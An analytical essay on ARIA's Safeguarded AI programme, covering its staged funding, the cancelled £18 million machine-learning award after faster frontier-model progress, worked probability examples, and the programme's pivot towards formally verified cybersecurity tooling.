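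| Part | Sceptics' claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | A tool that lets experts who aren't mathematicians model systems such as power grids and epidemics, and state what counts as safe |
| Machine learning | AI that provably meets such a specification couldn't compete economically | A controller for an important complex system, tested in simulation, that has proven safety bounds and outperforms uncertified ones |
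| Applications | Businesses would use ordinary AI anyway | An organisation that keeps a certified system in everyday use |

He wrote that succeeding at any one of these would make the programme valuable, and that succeeding at all three would show a viable path to safe transformative AI. This is an unusually clear statement that an agenda needs every part to reach its main goal but that each part is worth having on its own.

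Some parts depended on the rest more than others did, though, and the tooling depended least. The applications could hardly succeed if the other two parts failed, because no organisation can use a certified controller until somebody has specified what it must do and trained it to do that.

The timetable also made the parts depend on one another. ARIA expected the machine-learning team to approve the requirements for the software tools in May 2026 and to take over maintaining the code in autumn 2027. The application teams would use work from the other two parts to deliver products or real pilots by the end of 2027.

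### Paying in stages

Dalrymple originally planned to invite applications projects last. After experts commented on the plan, he moved the first call for them up to second, after the call for theory, so that possible users could tell the toolmakers what they needed. This was a sensible way to reduce risk, and it took little effort. ARIA reports that one of the early teams, SAILS, interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

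He also preferred applications in which scientists already understood the system and small measurement errors wouldn't ruin the predictions. These conditions made a successful demonstration more likely, but they also meant that even complete success would reveal little about whether anyone can adequately model a system that scientists don't understand well.

For machine learning, ARIA first offered a total of £1 million for up to five teams to write detailed plans over three and a half months. It then invited proposals for a single £18 million award to fund work in 2026 and 2027. Teams without a planning grant could also apply, but every applicant needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. ARIA hoped the small grants would reduce the risk of the large one, and warned that it might choose nobody.

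ARIA (2025) set aside £14.2 million for three to six teams to work on the software platform and its interfaces, and planned to decide after 12 months whether the teams should continue.

The planning grants could show whether a team had a credible technical plan and a suitable board, but not much about whether the machine learning would work. ARIA also didn't design them to find out whether the programme would still need that machine learning. However, ARIA did ask applicants how general progress in AI would affect their results, so the possibility that the programme would no longer need it wasn't a complete surprise.

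### Stopping the machine-learning award

ARIA abandoned the competition for the £18 million award close to the deadline of 1 October 2025. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's November interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought that many of the capabilities the programme needed would soon arrive "by default", and that a dedicated team was therefore much less valuable.

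He had already concluded that ARIA would more likely than not reject every applicant, but he hadn't thought of stopping so late in the process until ARIA's chief technology officer suggested it. The chief executive agreed when they called him.

Progress elsewhere can be a reason to move money as well as to save it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tooling and the applications each have a 0.5 chance of success, and that the machine learning has a 0.2 chance without the award and 0.6 with it. Spending the same money on tooling would raise the tooling's chance to 0.6. Now suppose that AI companies progress so fast that the machine learning has a 0.8 chance without the award and 0.85 with it.

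| Odds that all three parts succeed | No extra money | Award for machine learning | Same money for tooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress elsewhere | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Fast progress elsewhere | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The award is ten times as valuable as more tooling when progress elsewhere is slow, but tooling is about three times as valuable as the award when that progress is fast. In the fast case, the companies have made the machine learning nearly certain to arrive, so extra money for it adds little, and better tools are more likely to have the machine learning they need.

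This reasoning depends on the companies supplying the same part that ARIA had planned to buy. ARIA had wanted AI systems that could help write world models, reason consistently about them, check plans against specifications, and train controllers with a safer backup to take over when a check fails. The recent benchmarks of verified software support Dalrymple's forecast about checking. There is less evidence about world models, and companies that sell general-purpose AI probably have less reason to train certified controllers for power grids.

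ARIA had also wanted a new kind of organisation. The winner would have been a non-profit with exceptional security and a board that decided what to release, because AI that reliably meets any specification could also meet a harmful one. Using frontier models instead would not provide that organisation. The models also would not approve the toolmakers' requirements or maintain the code, so somebody else had to take on the jobs assigned to the machine-learning team in the timetable.

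Relying on outside models also requires those models to remain reasonably steerable. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, lists whether frontier models will do so through 2030 as an open question. A proof checker would catch an untrustworthy model's bad proofs, but it would not catch a subtly wrong specification that the model had helped people write.

Stopping earlier would have been better for the applicants, who were preparing proposals of 30 to 50 pages and looking for other funders. But their efforts did not justify spending £18 million on work that ARIA no longer thought it needed.

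### Conditions outside the laboratory

Even if all three demonstrations had worked, the original goal would still have needed governments and companies to choose gatekeepers over riskier AI. To explain why they might, Dalrymple described the choice as a game between two players, each of which can commit to safe designs or carry on with mainstream AI. In 2024, he estimated, people expected the safe route to take about 30 years of research and to provide only 3% of the economic value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. With those expectations, neither player would want an agreement.

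He hoped that a successful programme would change the expectations to about 13 years and 6%. The game would then become a *stag hunt*, in which cooperating is each player's best choice if the other cooperates too. Players can still fail to agree, because one who distrusts the other is better off acting alone. Agreement was therefore another required part of the agenda, though not one of the programme's technical areas. ARIA planned joint workshops and research with other countries, but funding alone couldn't secure an agreement between rivals.

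By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international consensus on gatekeepers was less likely. She didn't put a number on it or explain the judgement in detail. One plausible reason, suggested by Dalrymple's game, is that rivals will find it harder to promise 13 years of restraint if they expect powerful systems in three.

ARIA was more definite about another condition, that companies might keep the most dangerous AI from the public. It now regards that hypothesis as falsified. The certified applications were meant to show a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. That made most sense if the hypothesis was true, because a gatekeeper protects people much less if anyone can get similar capabilities without one.

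Faster progress in AI thus seems to have helped one part of the agenda while making the whole less likely to be used. In the example, it raised the chance of technical success from 0.05 to 0.20. If it also reduced the chance of agreement from 0.3 to 0.05, the chance of reaching the original goal fell from 0.015 to 0.01. Someone who looked only at the technical parts would think the agenda had become four times as promising.

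A smaller goal that needs no political agreement can be the better choice. Suppose the original goal is worth 100 and has a 0.2 chance of success if there is agreement, while using the tools to protect infrastructure is worth 5 and has a 0.4 chance of success. The smaller goal then has an expected value of 2. The original goal has an expected value of 1 if the chance of agreement is 0.05, and 6 if it is 0.3. The decision to change goals therefore depends heavily on a political forecast, which a funder of mathematics has no special ability to make.

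### A new purpose for the tools

Ammann had helped run the programme since before it began, and Dalrymple stayed on as its technical adviser. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann moved the £18 million into tooling, a larger sum than ARIA had originally set aside for the platform and interfaces together.

The programme now aims at *societal resilience*. ARIA wants large numbers of AI agents to help verify the software and infrastructure that society relies on, so that attacks and failures do less damage. Cybersecurity is the first priority, but power grids, supply chains and clinical trials are still possible applications.

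ARIA has good reasons for that order. AI is making sophisticated cyberattacks possible for more people, and software projects produce results faster than trials on physical infrastructure. There is also a precedent in HACMS, a programme at the American defence research agency DARPA. About a decade ago, it put formally verified components into real systems, including a crewed helicopter, and they withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. The work of proof grew too quickly as systems got larger, but ARIA expects AI to change that. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for the open-internet connections that water systems, power grids and air traffic control increasingly use in place of dedicated wires.

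The original applications funding mostly ended. ARIA cancelled the second call, which would have paid for full products in areas such as energy and transport. It let the first projects finish and said it might extend a few that had made exceptional progress.

A new call closed on 1 July 2026, with one track for teams that build and verify security-critical components and another for a team that attacks them. By mid-November, ARIA hadn't named the winners. It had also opened a rolling call for more builders, who will work in eight-week sprints, and a central partner will attack each system they verify. Applicants in the first batch were due to hear by 30 November, and ARIA had warned that it might fund none of them. So neither call has yet produced a system that anyone can judge.

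Some of the theory work has continued. ARIA's *Funded projects* showed in September 2026 that, of the 22 theory projects it funded, at least 11 were still active and at least seven had closed. A closed project may simply have finished, so the count doesn't show whether the new purpose made some of the theory unnecessary.

Private investors have also begun to pay for this kind of work. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, reports that a London startup raised $2.2 million for an AI tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. This suggests that some verified software would exist without ARIA's programme, though one small investment doesn't make ARIA's money redundant.

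### Foresight or a changed goal

ARIA can fairly claim to have planned for something like this. Before any part had failed, Dalrymple wrote that any one success would be valuable. He also expected the original programme to build up "large-scale civilisational resilience" against rogue AI, so the 2026 aim predates the cancellation. ARIA had planned from the beginning to make the tools open-source and keep the machine-learning work largely secret, which made the tools much easier for other people to use if the rest of the plan failed. Because ARIA paid in stages, it had committed only the planning grants to machine learning when it cancelled that work.

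However, the tools are now intended for cybersecurity, which wasn't among the dozen or so fields, from robots to epidemics, in Dalrymple's 2024 list of possible applications. A verified firewall would be useful, but it wouldn't refute the claim that nobody can specify safety in the real world, because a firewall's behaviour depends mainly on its code and very little on the weather, human bodies or what people want.

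The order of events also fits a search for a new use for the tools. ARIA first cancelled the machine-learning award. Dalrymple then offered the firewall as a hypothesis in November, and the full thesis followed six months later. Kathleen Fisher, who was about to become ARIA's chief executive when he gave that interview, had led HACMS. Her experience may have made cybersecurity more attractive for reasons unrelated to the tools' value, but it also gave ARIA someone who knew the field's record well.

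The new definition of success is also loose. Ammann wants credible demonstrations before the programme ends in 2027, which is a reasonable test, but she expects the most consequential applications to come later, from other people. That is often true of infrastructure, but it also means that the programme won't be marked down if those applications don't exist in 2027.

ARIA seems to have foreseen that the tools would be useful, but not what they would be used for. It deserves credit for paying in stages and for choosing tools that other people could use, though not for predicting the value of verified firewalls. Changing a goal openly is acceptable when the forecasts behind it fail. However, a verified firewall should count as progress towards a gatekeeper for power grids only if the same tools also make it easier to model a grid.

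It's hard to generalise from this. Almost all the public evidence about the decision comes from ARIA itself, and ARIA didn't publish the probabilities it was revising, so nobody can check whether it changed its mind by the right amount. Nor can anyone know what an £18 million team would have achieved. The outcome might also have looked much worse if progress elsewhere had replaced the tooling and left ARIA with a secretive machine-learning laboratory with no tools to work with.

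The attacks on the first verified systems will provide some independent evidence, but surviving them won't by itself justify the extra money for tooling, because DARPA's verified components survived attacks a decade ago. ARIA argues that its tools will make such systems much cheaper to build, so the useful test is to compare what it costs teams to verify the same component with ARIA's tools and with existing ones such as Lean. If the costs are similar, the £18 million will have added little, however secure the firewall is.
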